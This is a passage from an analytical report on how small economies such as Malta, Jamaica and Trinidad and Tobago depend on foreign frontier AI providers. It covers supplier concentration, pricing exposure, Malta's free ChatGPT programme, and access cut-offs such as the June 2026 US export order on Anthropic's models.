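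AI can also damage a small economy's exports directly. If an American airline replaces its Jamaican call centre with a chatbot, Jamaica loses export earnings, as Fiji did when borders closed to tourists in 2020. This would happen even if nobody in Jamaica used AI, and a backup model or a better contract with a provider would not prevent it. The loss might also last longer than Fiji's, because tourists came back when the borders opened, but an airline satisfied with its chatbot has little reason to rehire the call centre.

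One case falls between these two kinds of loss. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI, an American company that pays people around the world to label data for training models, withdrew entire countries' access to its platform overnight and without explanation. The workers lost an export market because of a foreign AI company's decision, so their countries suffered an export shock, although it came as abruptly as a cut-off.

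### Why banking is the closest match

Correspondent accounts, like AI models, are an input that small economies buy from a few private firms abroad. The fees are small compared with the business that depends on the accounts. Belize lost its accounts because foreign rules aimed at money launderers raised the cost of serving it above what it brought in, even though the banks had no dispute with the country. An AI provider could leave a small market for the same reason.

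In an example with invented numbers, new American rules on checking foreign customers cost a provider $500,000 a year for each country it serves. A microstate with 1,000 subscribers paying $25 a month would bring in $300,000 a year, so the provider would do better to leave. An island with 133,000 subscriptions at the same price would bring in about $40 million, and the cost would matter little. On these assumptions the risk falls mainly on the smallest states, while Malta or Trinidad and Tobago would probably keep their access. If the rules also carried the threat of large fines, as banking rules did, providers might leave larger markets too.

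The banking history also suggests that AI providers would withdraw from most countries gradually, by raising prices, dropping certain services or kinds of customer, and leaving the country to second-rank suppliers. A hotel in a global chain could keep using its parent's contract while the family-owned hotel next door lost access. This would handicap local firms, even if it hardly showed in national growth figures.

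The comparison with correspondent banking is imperfect, and some differences favour AI buyers. A correspondent bank has to worry about its client's own customers, whereas an AI provider can sell a subscription to a stranger with a credit card, so small markets are cheap to serve unless the law changes. Dollar payments also tend to end up at American banks, which a bank in Belize can avoid only to a limited extent, while AI buyers can turn to Chinese providers or run models themselves. The main disadvantage for AI buyers is speed. Belize's accounts closed over several months, but a provider can switch off a model hosted on its own or a cloud company's machines in minutes.

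### The oil comparison

Yew and colleagues compare companies that sell "sovereign AI" to governments with the American and British companies that ran Middle Eastern oilfields before governments there nationalised them. The AI companies sell data centres, cloud services and models that supposedly give a country control of its own technology.

Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians to tell a flattering story about it. Yew and colleagues find similar language in Nvidia's marketing. In Iran, the company that later became BP answered disputes over pay and profits with complicated royalty formulas, which shifted the argument to arithmetic while the company kept control of the oil. Yew and colleagues think the "sovereignty controls" that cloud companies now sell, such as encryption, can similarly turn a question about power into a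 technical one.

Yew and colleagues' most useful parallel is about training. Even after nationalisation, oil-producing countries depended on foreign experts, because foreign companies had mostly taught local workers to operate particular machines and had kept the engineering elsewhere. Nvidia says it has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, but some of its tools need a paid licence for serious use, and the price rises with the number of chips. Yew and colleagues suggest judging such programmes by how much skill they transfer. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on local training, research and wages. A small government could apply similar criteria to a company offering free AI courses, because switching providers is harder when staff know only one company's tools.

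The comparison with oil producers fails on a central point, as Yew and colleagues partly acknowledge. Oil companies paid for access to something the host country had, while AI companies sell something the customer lacks. Saudi Arabia could eventually take over the wells because they were on its territory. If Malta nationalised a data centre, it would get the building and the chips, but the best models would still belong to companies abroad. Most smaller economies therefore cannot gain control the way oil producers did.

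Oil importers seem a better comparison for small states, but their main protections, storage and resale, don't work for hosted AI either. An importer can store fuel. Singapore's reserves could in theory meet its own demand for more than 200 days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tonga, the Cook Islands and Tuvalu had little more than a month's supply before this year's shock, according to UNDP's *The spikes and lags that draw out energy shocks in the Pacific*. Even a month gives a government time to find another cargo. Oil is also easy to resell, so a country that one producer refuses to supply can often buy from a trader.

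A ministry can save a hosted model's past answers but can't stockpile future ones, because the model produces each answer on request. It can't count on a middleman either, because a cloud company that resells a model needs the provider's permission and has to obey the same export rules. However, a ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it at almost no cost, which an importer can't do with diesel.

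## When reliance on a few suppliers becomes dependence

Whether a buyer is dependent on a supplier depends on how much harm a break would cause even after the buyer had looked for a replacement, and on which side would suffer more. A ministry can't stockpile a hosted model's answers, but that alone doesn't make it dependent on the company that sells them, because it may be able to switch to another provider.

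### Defining dependence

The American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished a country's sensitivity from its vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how much a change abroad harms the country before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability is how much the change still harms it after it has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can open its own wells at moderate cost, that country is much less vulnerable.

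Keeping a second model ready counts as resilience in Briguglio's scheme, but in Keohane and Nye's it reduces vulnerability itself. For a buyer of AI that loses its provider, their two costs are roughly:

sensitivity = loss per day × days until a replacement works

vulnerability = cost of moving + (yearly shortfall × years it lasts)

The shortfall is whatever makes the replacement worse than the original, such as a higher price or poorer answers.

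In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how large countries use trade to gain power over small ones. Both sides lose if trade stops, but the side that would lose less has power over the other. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Germany could therefore threaten to stop buying Bulgarian goods, a threat Bulgaria could not match.

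An economy therefore depends on a supplier for a particular use if losing the supplier would seriously harm the economy even after it had adapted, and would harm the supplier much less. A supplier here means any source that a single decision can cut off, whether that is one company or all the companies under one government.

When a company or a government can choose whether to end a supply relationship, the side that would lose less can demand something in return for staying. This imbalance makes little difference when a provider goes bankrupt, since the buyer suffers either way.

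*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies a newer version of this argument, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, to AI. Farrell and Newman showed that a state hosting the hub of a global network, such as the one banks use for payment messages, can cut others off or watch what passes through. With AI, the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. A small state that sends its files to a foreign model may therefore give the provider's home state a chance to read them or to cut off the service.

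### Counting suppliers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Hirschman devised an early version to show how far a country's trade depended on a few partner countries, and Orris Herfindahl later applied nearly the same formula to American steel companies. The modern version squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds the results. It runs from close to 0, for a market with many tiny sellers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

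Suppose a country buys 60% of its AI from one vendor, 30% from another and 10% from a third:

60² + 30² + 10² = 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600

If the two largest vendors are under the same government, the country has only two suppliers at the level of jurisdictions, with shares of 90% and 10%:

90² + 10² = 8,100 + 100 = 8,200

Dividing these numbers by 10,000 gives the probability that two dollars picked at random from the country's AI spending went to the same vendor (46%) or to vendors under the same government (82%).

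Counting the two large vendors as one adds 3,600 to the index (2 × 60 × 30). That is right only if whatever stops one also stops the other. If that happens half the time, half of the increase applies and the index is 6,400. Washington's June 2026 order restricting access to models covered only Anthropic's, so American providers aren't always cut off together. But Woodward and Rogoyski expect the precedent to spread, and cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A figure near 8,200 seems fair for those systems, and a lower one for ordinary chatbots.

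The cloud market shows the same gap between concentration by firm and concentration by jurisdiction. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) gives 2024 market shares of 32% for Amazon, 23% for Microsoft and 10% for Google. The squares of these shares add up to 1,653. If no other firm was larger than Google, the remaining 35% of the market adds at most 325, so the index lies between 1,653 and 1,978, close to the antitrust line. All three companies are American, so their combined 65% share puts the index by jurisdiction at 4,225 or more, depending on the share of other American firms.

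A government also needs to know the index for its own purchases, because the world market shows which alternatives exist but not whether the government uses them. A ministry that buys only ChatGPT scores 10,000 however many rivals OpenAI has. Neither figure proves dependence, because the index doesn't measure how much the product matters or how fast a buyer can replace it. A country that gets all its staplers from one factory also scores 10,000, but losing that supplier would do little harm.

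### Who holds the compute and the models

The most quoted figures come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that tracks government-backed AI projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says that 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI is in the United States and China. That figure is based on data from Epoch AI, a research group, which estimated in May 2025 that the United States had three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%.

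Newer data suggest that the American share is growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares total less than 90%, but that doesn't show that compute is spreading out, because they measure where chips went, not the performance of large clusters. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

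Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter. American and Chinese firms run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

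Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's 2026 finding that the 50 top-ranked models all come from the United States and China. In the August update of its page, CNAS writes "virtually all", based on a public leaderboard. Among broader counts, Stanford's AI Index lists 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China, Fortune (2026) reports. South Korea's science ministry, quoted in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), counted 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models in Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025. Buyers that need the best models therefore have two countries to choose from, while those that can accept less capable ones have a few more.

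Measured by revenue, even the choice between two countries is lopsided. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so the invented 90–10 split above is not far from the real one. This comparison leaves out Google, however, and it understates Chinese influence because downloads of free Chinese models add nothing to their makers' sales.

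### Testing the definition

If Trinidad and Tobago's education ministry split its AI purchases equally among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, its concentration index by vendor would be 3,333. The ministry would not depend on any one company, because it could drop one that raised prices or failed. But it would still depend on the United States if no supplier elsewhere could soon take over the work, because the US government could order all three to stop supplying it.

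The three vendors also have to sell different models. In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through different cloud companies lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the clouds. Two clouds that resell the same model therefore count as one supplier for this risk.

Adding a Chinese provider would bring in a second government, but small states may suffer politically for it. In May 2025 Malaysia, a much larger economy than Trinidad and Tobago, announced that its national AI system would run on servers from the Chinese company Huawei. It dropped the plan after American pressure, as Dale recounts.

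A foreign model running in a domestic data centre is harder to classify. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, while Vietnamese companies hold one. A government does not gain control just by having either the headquarters or the work in its country.

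A data centre in Valletta is on Maltese territory, so Malta's courts can bind the operator and its inspectors can enter the building. But if an American company runs the model there, that company can still switch it off from California. Singh and Sengupta (2025) similarly warn in *Sovereign AI* that a country that requires data to stay at home remains reliant on foreign cloud services, interfaces and pre-trained models.

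Malta would be less dependent on foreign AI providers if its government's own staff ran an open-weight model on machines the government controls. It would still need foreign chips as the old ones wore out, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the government-backed infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. But a country can use the chips it already owns for years.

The third test case is an invented tax office that spends very little on AI but can't work without it. The office pays $200,000 a year for a model that reads and sorts tax returns. If the provider leaves, restoring normal service takes two months. As a result, $100 million of revenue arrives two months late, and the government borrows to cover the gap at 6% a year, which costs $1 million in interest. The outcome then depends on who can take over the work.

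| | Another model can do the work | Only clerks can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Annual AI bill before the break | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of late revenue | $1 million | $1 million |
| One-off cost of moving | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra cost in each later year | none | $800,000 |

The $800,000 is the pay of 40 clerks at $25,000 each, minus the AI bill the office no longer pays. The office is equally sensitive in both columns, since the interruption costs five times its annual AI bill. It is dependent only if clerks are the sole replacement. If another model is available, the office faces two months of severe disruption and then operates as before.

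### Whether smaller economies are dependent

A smaller economy is fully dependent on frontier AI providers for a given use only if the input matters, its suppliers are few and can fail together, substitutes are slow to arrive, and the provider needs the buyer less than the buyer needs the provider.

Computer security gives the best reason to think access to frontier AI matters. In 2022, before AI could do much of an attacker's work, criminals caused a national emergency in Costa Rica by locking government computers for ransom. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 for a full attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski infer that a country whose defenders lack equally good models will fall behind its attackers. They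 also say most of the danger is in the future, because basic mistakes still account for most successful break-ins and much defensive work, such as checking logs and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model. Access to frontier AI therefore matters for some uses now and probably for more later.

Suppliers could also fail together for reasons other than export orders. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that frontier companies have borrowed and raised money far ahead of their earnings, so a loss of confidence among investors could hit several of them in the same month. They think buyouts are more likely than closures. A buyout would keep the service running, but the new owner might raise prices or slow development. Most providers also rely on the same chip designers, and Dale puts Nvidia's share of demand for AI chips at around 80%. A single shock could therefore weaken many providers, though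 it would take longer to reach users than an order to switch off a model.

The more a buyer has built around a model, the longer it takes to replace. An office that has put a model inside its own software must redo its instructions and tests, get security approval again, retrain its staff and sign a new contract. If it paid to tune a hosted model on its own records, it usually loses that work too, because the tuned version stays on the provider's machines. In a small administration, the same few technical staff do all of this. The June 2026 order took effect within days, faster than any procurement process could respond.

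A national model is an even slower substitute. Most government-backed model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The models that countries train from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion. The first project that CNAS has recorded in the Pacific, in Papua New Guinea, launched this year.

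Two facts weaken this premise. First, a weak model can be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it does so better than a model from Meta. Second, the cost of a given level of performance falls over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed about every eight months, which reduces it to an eighth after two years. Substitutes therefore become easier to get each year for an office that needs only a fixed standard, but not for one that has to match attackers or foreign competitors.

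Providers need foreign customers, which is the main objection to the claim that they need the buyer less than the buyer needs them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a growing share of American providers' revenue comes from abroad, which makes withdrawal commercially unattractive. They answer that the June 2026 order overrode the company's commercial interest. Washington made that decision but did not lose the sales, so the need for foreign revenue restrains the government less than it does the company.

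The objection also concerns foreign customers as a group, and one small economy is a tiny part of that group. The invented island of one million people spends $40 million a year on foreign AI, which is 0.1% of the sales of a provider with sales of $40 billion. If those sales were growing by 50% a year, the provider would replace the island's business in less than a day. On the earlier assumptions, the island could lose $50 million from a three-month interruption.

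Chip sales show a similar imbalance. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. CNAS finds that ten countries account for roughly 90% of disclosed spending on such projects, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. If Nvidia's sales follow the same pattern, all the other countries' projects together make up about 1.5% of its AI sales.

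Small states also lack the bargaining power that Europe, Japan and South Korea have. American technology companies need those economies' chipmaking machines, materials and memory, according to the Brookings article.

Small economies get some protection from sharing providers with larger customers. When a provider shuts off a model worldwide, its large customers press the provider to restore it, and small ones benefit even though they have no influence of their own. Large customers can also build alternatives. Europe built Galileo, a rival to GPS, partly because the United States could deny access to the GPS signal, and people in small states can now use Galileo for free.

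This protection fails when a government treats countries differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to American AI chips and capped sales to most other countries. Malta, Singapore, and Trinidad and Tobago were not among the eighteen. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the legal powers behind it and used them for the June 2026 order.

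## Exposure to prices

Providers change their prices far more often than governments cut off access. In September 2026 OpenAI charged twice as much for text sent to its new flagship model as it had for the previous one, and in November it cut that price by a fifth. A buyer in Malta or Jamaica has no influence on either decision. The harm depends on how much the buyer spends on AI and whether it needs the newest model or only one that meets a fixed standard.

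### The newest model and a fixed standard

Providers charge separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model writes (output). GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August 2025, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to the third-party price list *OpenAI API Pricing*. Eastmoney's Chinese financial news item *OpenAI上调GPT6 Astra的API定价* (2026) lists $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, which replaced it as OpenAI's top model in September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November at lower rates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), and now costs $8 and $40.

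This table gives the monthly bill of an invented office that sends 100 million tokens and receives 20 million, at OpenAI's standard rates.

| Model | Place in OpenAI's range | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | flagship from August 2025 | 1.25 | 10 | $325 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | flagship until September 2026 | 5 | 30 | $1,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | flagship from September 2026 | 10 | 50 | $2,000 |
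| GPT-6.2 Astra | flagship from November 2026 | 8 | 40 | $1,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | everyday model | 2 | 10 | $400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | cheapest model | 0.10 | 0.50 | $20 |

An office that always used the flagship model would pay almost five times as much as it did fifteen months earlier. The actual increase is probably smaller because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newest models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks.

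Flagship prices have no common direction across the industry. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, found in May that Google's prices were tripling each year while Anthropic's were flat or falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that time explains only about 3% of the variation in flagship prices. Models that reason at length before they answer cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't, which outweighs any trend. Below the flagship tier, prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier.

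A buyer whose needs stay the same does better than those halving times suggest, since each year's cheap model is also more capable than the last. Epoch AI first estimated that the price of matching an older model's test scores fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The earlier work ignored the long answers of reasoning models and was vulnerable to models that had, in effect, practised for the tests. In one example behind the new figure, a model in April 2025 needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By December a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

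In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole test by the price of those tokens, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For software engineering, they had too few observations to rule out no decline.

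If prices follow the 5- to 10-fold annual decline, work that cost the office $325 a month with GPT-5 would cost $33 to $65 a month after a year. A ministry that only needs documents sorted to last year's standard can expect its bill to fall. Network defenders don't get the same savings because they have to keep up with attackers. OpenAI charges $20 and $100 per million tokens for its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, twice the rate for GPT-6 Astra.

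Some of the decline in prices could reverse. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers, and compares this to the excessive competition that followed early electricity liberalisation. But technology seems to account for most of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold reduction a year to better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. Combined, these would reduce prices about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, if every provider doubled its prices to cover its costs, a buyer free to move to newer models would be back at the old price in about six months.

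### How a small buyer ends up paying more

Textbook economics has a formula for the most profitable price when a seller has market power:

price = cost × e ÷ (e − 1)

Here e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a provider spends $9 a month to serve each subscriber. In a country whose users would readily switch, e might be 4, making the most profitable price $12. In a country that has built its systems around the provider's models, e might be 2, making it $18. The harder it is to leave, the higher the price. The country's size isn't in the formula, but earlier examples suggest that leaving is harder for a small administration with few technical staff.

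Competition still limits what providers can charge. In the summer of 2026 the three largest American labs cut prices within weeks of each other, and OpenAI reduced its cheapest model's price by 80%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts about four months behind the best closed ones, limit how long anyone can charge a premium for a given capability. Shopping around among cloud companies saves little, however. Amazon and Microsoft list GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as OpenAI, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

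A provider that knows where its customers are can charge each country a different price, and buyers can't avoid this by reselling to each other, as they can with oil. So far, public prices differ little. ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, costs $20 a month in the United States, Britain and the EU, according to the Miami Herald's *Sam Altman's bold new ChatGPT deal puts Malta ahead of U.S. citizens*. The clearest surcharge is the 10% OpenAI adds for processing data in a chosen region on models released since March 2026. A Maltese ministry that must keep its files in the EU would pay $8.80 where others pay $8. Country pricing could help poorer buyers, since sellers have good reason to charge less where incomes are low. The risk of higher prices falls mostly on rich small economies such as Singapore and Malta.

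Cheap introductory terms are already common. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price of $4 per million input tokens, instead of $5, until 30 November 2026. For Ultrafast, its fastest service, it charges three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. Buyers can plan for both increases because OpenAI published the dates. A free year with no published renewal price is harder to plan for, unless the contract caps the price or several small states buy together.

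When computing power is short, providers can ration it instead of raising the list price. OpenAI limits how much subscribers can use some of its tools over five-hour and weekly periods. If a tighter limit lets a subscriber do only 80% of the work she used to do, she pays 25% more per task, though her bill is still $20. Business customers can pay double the standard rate for OpenAI's Fast mode to avoid the queue. OpenAI is also winding down Flex, which offered half-price answers to customers who could wait, and instead gives discounts of 30% to 40% on overnight-style jobs with its newest models. None of these rules targets small countries, but they favour customers who can pay more.

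OpenAI sets its prices in US dollars, so customers elsewhere pay more when their currency weakens. If a currency loses 20% of its dollar value, a $20 subscription costs 25% more in local money. The events that weaken a small state's currency, such as a collapse in tourism, also cut its income, so subscriptions become more expensive when people have less to spend. A country that fixes its currency to the dollar, as the Maldives does, avoids this increase but may run short of dollars. Its banks may then cap card spending abroad, and subscriptions can lapse as a result. Malta, which uses the euro, is less exposed to these risks.

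Finally, customers are exposed to price changes when providers retire older models. OpenAI no longer offers new users fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a customer's own examples. Existing customers can keep their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models, and it has already marked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for retirement. The hypothetical office would pay $144 a month for a tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Once that model is retired, the office would pay $20 a month if GPT-6 Luna could do the job, or $400 if it needed GPT-6.2 Sol.

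Research on AI prices tends to leave out price increases for old models. Gundlach and colleagues sometimes found such increases, usually because cheap hosts had stopped offering the model, and excluded them. That makes sense for measuring technical progress, but an office tied to an old model has to pay the higher price.

Moving to a cheaper model also costs money, so falling prices benefit large users sooner than small ones, even when everyone faces the same price list. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Sol, released in the same month as GPT-6 Astra, nearly matches it at a fifth of the price. The invented office would save $1,600 a month by switching. If testing and approving the new model cost $50,000, as in the earlier tax office example, the office would need more than two and a half years to recover that cost. An agency with ten times the workload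 would recover it in about three months.

### Malta's free year

Malta is a clear example of a small state accepting a generous offer whose later price is unknown. After the government announced a national AI course in its 2026 budget, the deputy prime minister, Ian Borg, held meetings in Silicon Valley, and Maltese diplomats put OpenAI in touch with the country's digital regulator. On 16 May 2026 the government launched AI for Everyone, a free online course in Maltese and English for residents aged 14 and over. Those who complete the roughly two hours of core material get a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). OpenAI (2026) describes the programme as open to all citizens and expects to extend it to Maltese people abroad.

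Neither Malta nor OpenAI has disclosed what Malta pays. Opposition MP Darren Carabott asked the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, to put the agreement before parliament. Schembri refused because it contains commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott read it in confidence, according to the Maltese news outlet Illum's November report, *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. The €100 million budget often mentioned in press coverage covers all of Malta's spending on digitalisation, including cybersecurity and robotics. Secrecy also helps OpenAI in its next negotiation, since Iceland or Estonia can't use Malta's price as a benchmark.

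At list price ($240 a year), ChatGPT Plus for all of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents would cost about $138 million a year, or roughly half a percent of GDP. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) estimates about $130 million, using a smaller population figure. The actual cost must be far lower because children under 14 don't qualify, some people choose Microsoft's product, and OpenAI presumably gave a large discount.

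Most residents have also not taken up the offer. BusinessNow.mt reported that more than 29,000 people registered in the first seven weeks, and 15,839 finished and received a subscription. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, or 5.6% of residents. Completions fell from about 2,300 a week to about 900. If all 32,000 had chosen ChatGPT Plus, their subscriptions would be worth $7.7 million at list price, less than 6% of the upper bound.

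Each free year starts when the user activates it, so the earliest subscriptions end in May 2027. Users can then pay or return to the free version, and they keep their chats either way, according to Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*. In The Next Web's view, OpenAI wants people who would never have bought a subscription to become long-term customers. That may be difficult in Malta, where nearly half of people already used generative AI in 2025, but most users have evidently either not heard of the offer or not thought the paid version worth a two-hour course. Many of those who took the course will probably not pay $240 a year. If a quarter of them did, Maltese households would spend about $1.9 million.

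The government could also come under pressure to extend the free period. At list price, this would cost up to $7.7 million a year for the people who have finished so far. That is well under a tenth of the digitalisation budget, but the cost would grow with each new person who finishes. Malaysia, a much larger economy, limits this risk by capping its free subscriptions at 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). Malta has an advantage in any renewal talks because its programme already has two suppliers, and it can use competition between them to seek better terms.

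Malta's public service may be more exposed to price increases than its residents are. In 2025 the government introduced Microsoft Copilot across its administration, with training and a support centre. A student can go back to a free chatbot, but a department that has reorganised its work around Copilot would find it hard to refuse a price increase at renewal.

### What a price rise costs a country

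Economists use a simple rule for the loss from dearer imports:

loss (% of GDP) ≈ spending on the import (% of GDP) × price rise (%)

When the price of an import rises, a country that keeps buying the same amount must cut its other spending by about the import's share of GDP times the price increase. If it spends 0.5% of GDP on foreign AI and the price doubles, it loses about 0.5% of GDP (0.5 × 100%). If it spends 10% of GDP on imported fuel and the price rises by half, it loses about 5% (10 × 50%). For an island with a GDP of $10 billion, the loss would be $50 million from the AI price increase and $500 million from the fuel price increase.

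The rule slightly overstates the harm, because buyers cut back when prices rise. If AI prices doubled and the island halved its use in response, its bill would stay the same and its loss would be about 0.35% of GDP. The loss is smaller because the uses it gave up were worth less than the new price. Buyers have less room to cut back on fuel.

Malta's current exposure is even smaller. If the price of ChatGPT Plus doubled to $40 a month and all 32,000 course graduates kept paying for it, they would pay an extra $7.7 million a year, or about 0.03% of GDP. Firms and ministries also buy AI, and no published figure covers their spending, but even a loss of 0.5% of GDP would be mild. For now, price is a minor risk to small economies as a whole.

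A single firm can be much more exposed than its country. If a Maltese software exporter spends 15% of its budget on AI, its costs would rise by 15% if the price of AI doubled. The firm might keep its customers if the price doubled everywhere, because its foreign competitors would face a similar increase. If the price doubled only in Malta, it would have to absorb the increase or lose orders, so price increases limited to their own country are the worst kind for exporters.

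Future exposure depends on the share of GDP spent on AI, which could grow even as the price of each task falls, if people find enough new uses for the models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute, part of which is for training, is growing 4-fold a year. This suggests that the company expects demand to grow much faster than prices fall. If an economy's spending on AI started at 0.5% of GDP and that share grew by half each year, it would reach 5% in a little under six years. If the price then doubled, the increase would cost about 5% of GDP, as much as the fuel shock does now. Singapore, already one of the heaviest users, would probably reach that share long before Papua New Guinea.

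## Exposure to access cut-offs

An access cut-off occurs when a foreign decision or failure ends or limits the use of a model. Unlike with a price rise, the buyer cannot keep full access by paying more. The buyer's options depend largely on the cause. A company may reverse its decision if enough customers complain, and engineers can repair a cable, but a government that bars foreigners from a model has little reason to respond to objections from a small economy such as Trinidad and Tobago.

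### Company rules, bankruptcies and broken cables

Providers choose which countries they serve, and the lists published by OpenAI and Anthropic both leave out China and Russia. Most small states are on the lists, though they may have to wait for a product. Anthropic, for example, opened its Claude website to people in the United States and Britain in July 2023, and to the EU, including Malta, only in May 2024.

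A firm can also lose access because of its owners. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't buy Claude, although Anthropic serves Singapore.

Providers sometimes release a new model only to customers they choose. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix security holes before attackers did. ORF Middle East, a think tank, knew of no publicly announced member from outside the United States. When Anthropic proposed expanding the group to 120, the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Singapore's central bank called in the heads of major banks to discuss the new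 risk of cyberattacks, but on 5 May a senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos.

No frontier provider has gone bankrupt, and a rival would probably buy one that did. Local resellers are a greater risk. If a Valletta company that sells a Maltese-language assistant failed, an insurer using it would lose the service even if the underlying American model kept running.

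Technical faults are the most common cause of access cut-offs, and they usually last hours. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted websites and apps around the world for about 15 hours. Small islands are also vulnerable to damage to the cable that connects them to the rest of the world. A volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, and the repair took about five weeks, though satellite links restored some service sooner. Contracts with several AI providers would have been little help, because all of them would have needed the same cable.

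### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US government first used export controls to withdraw a running model on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to customers worldwide three days earlier, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group.

At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Washington time, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", meaning anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

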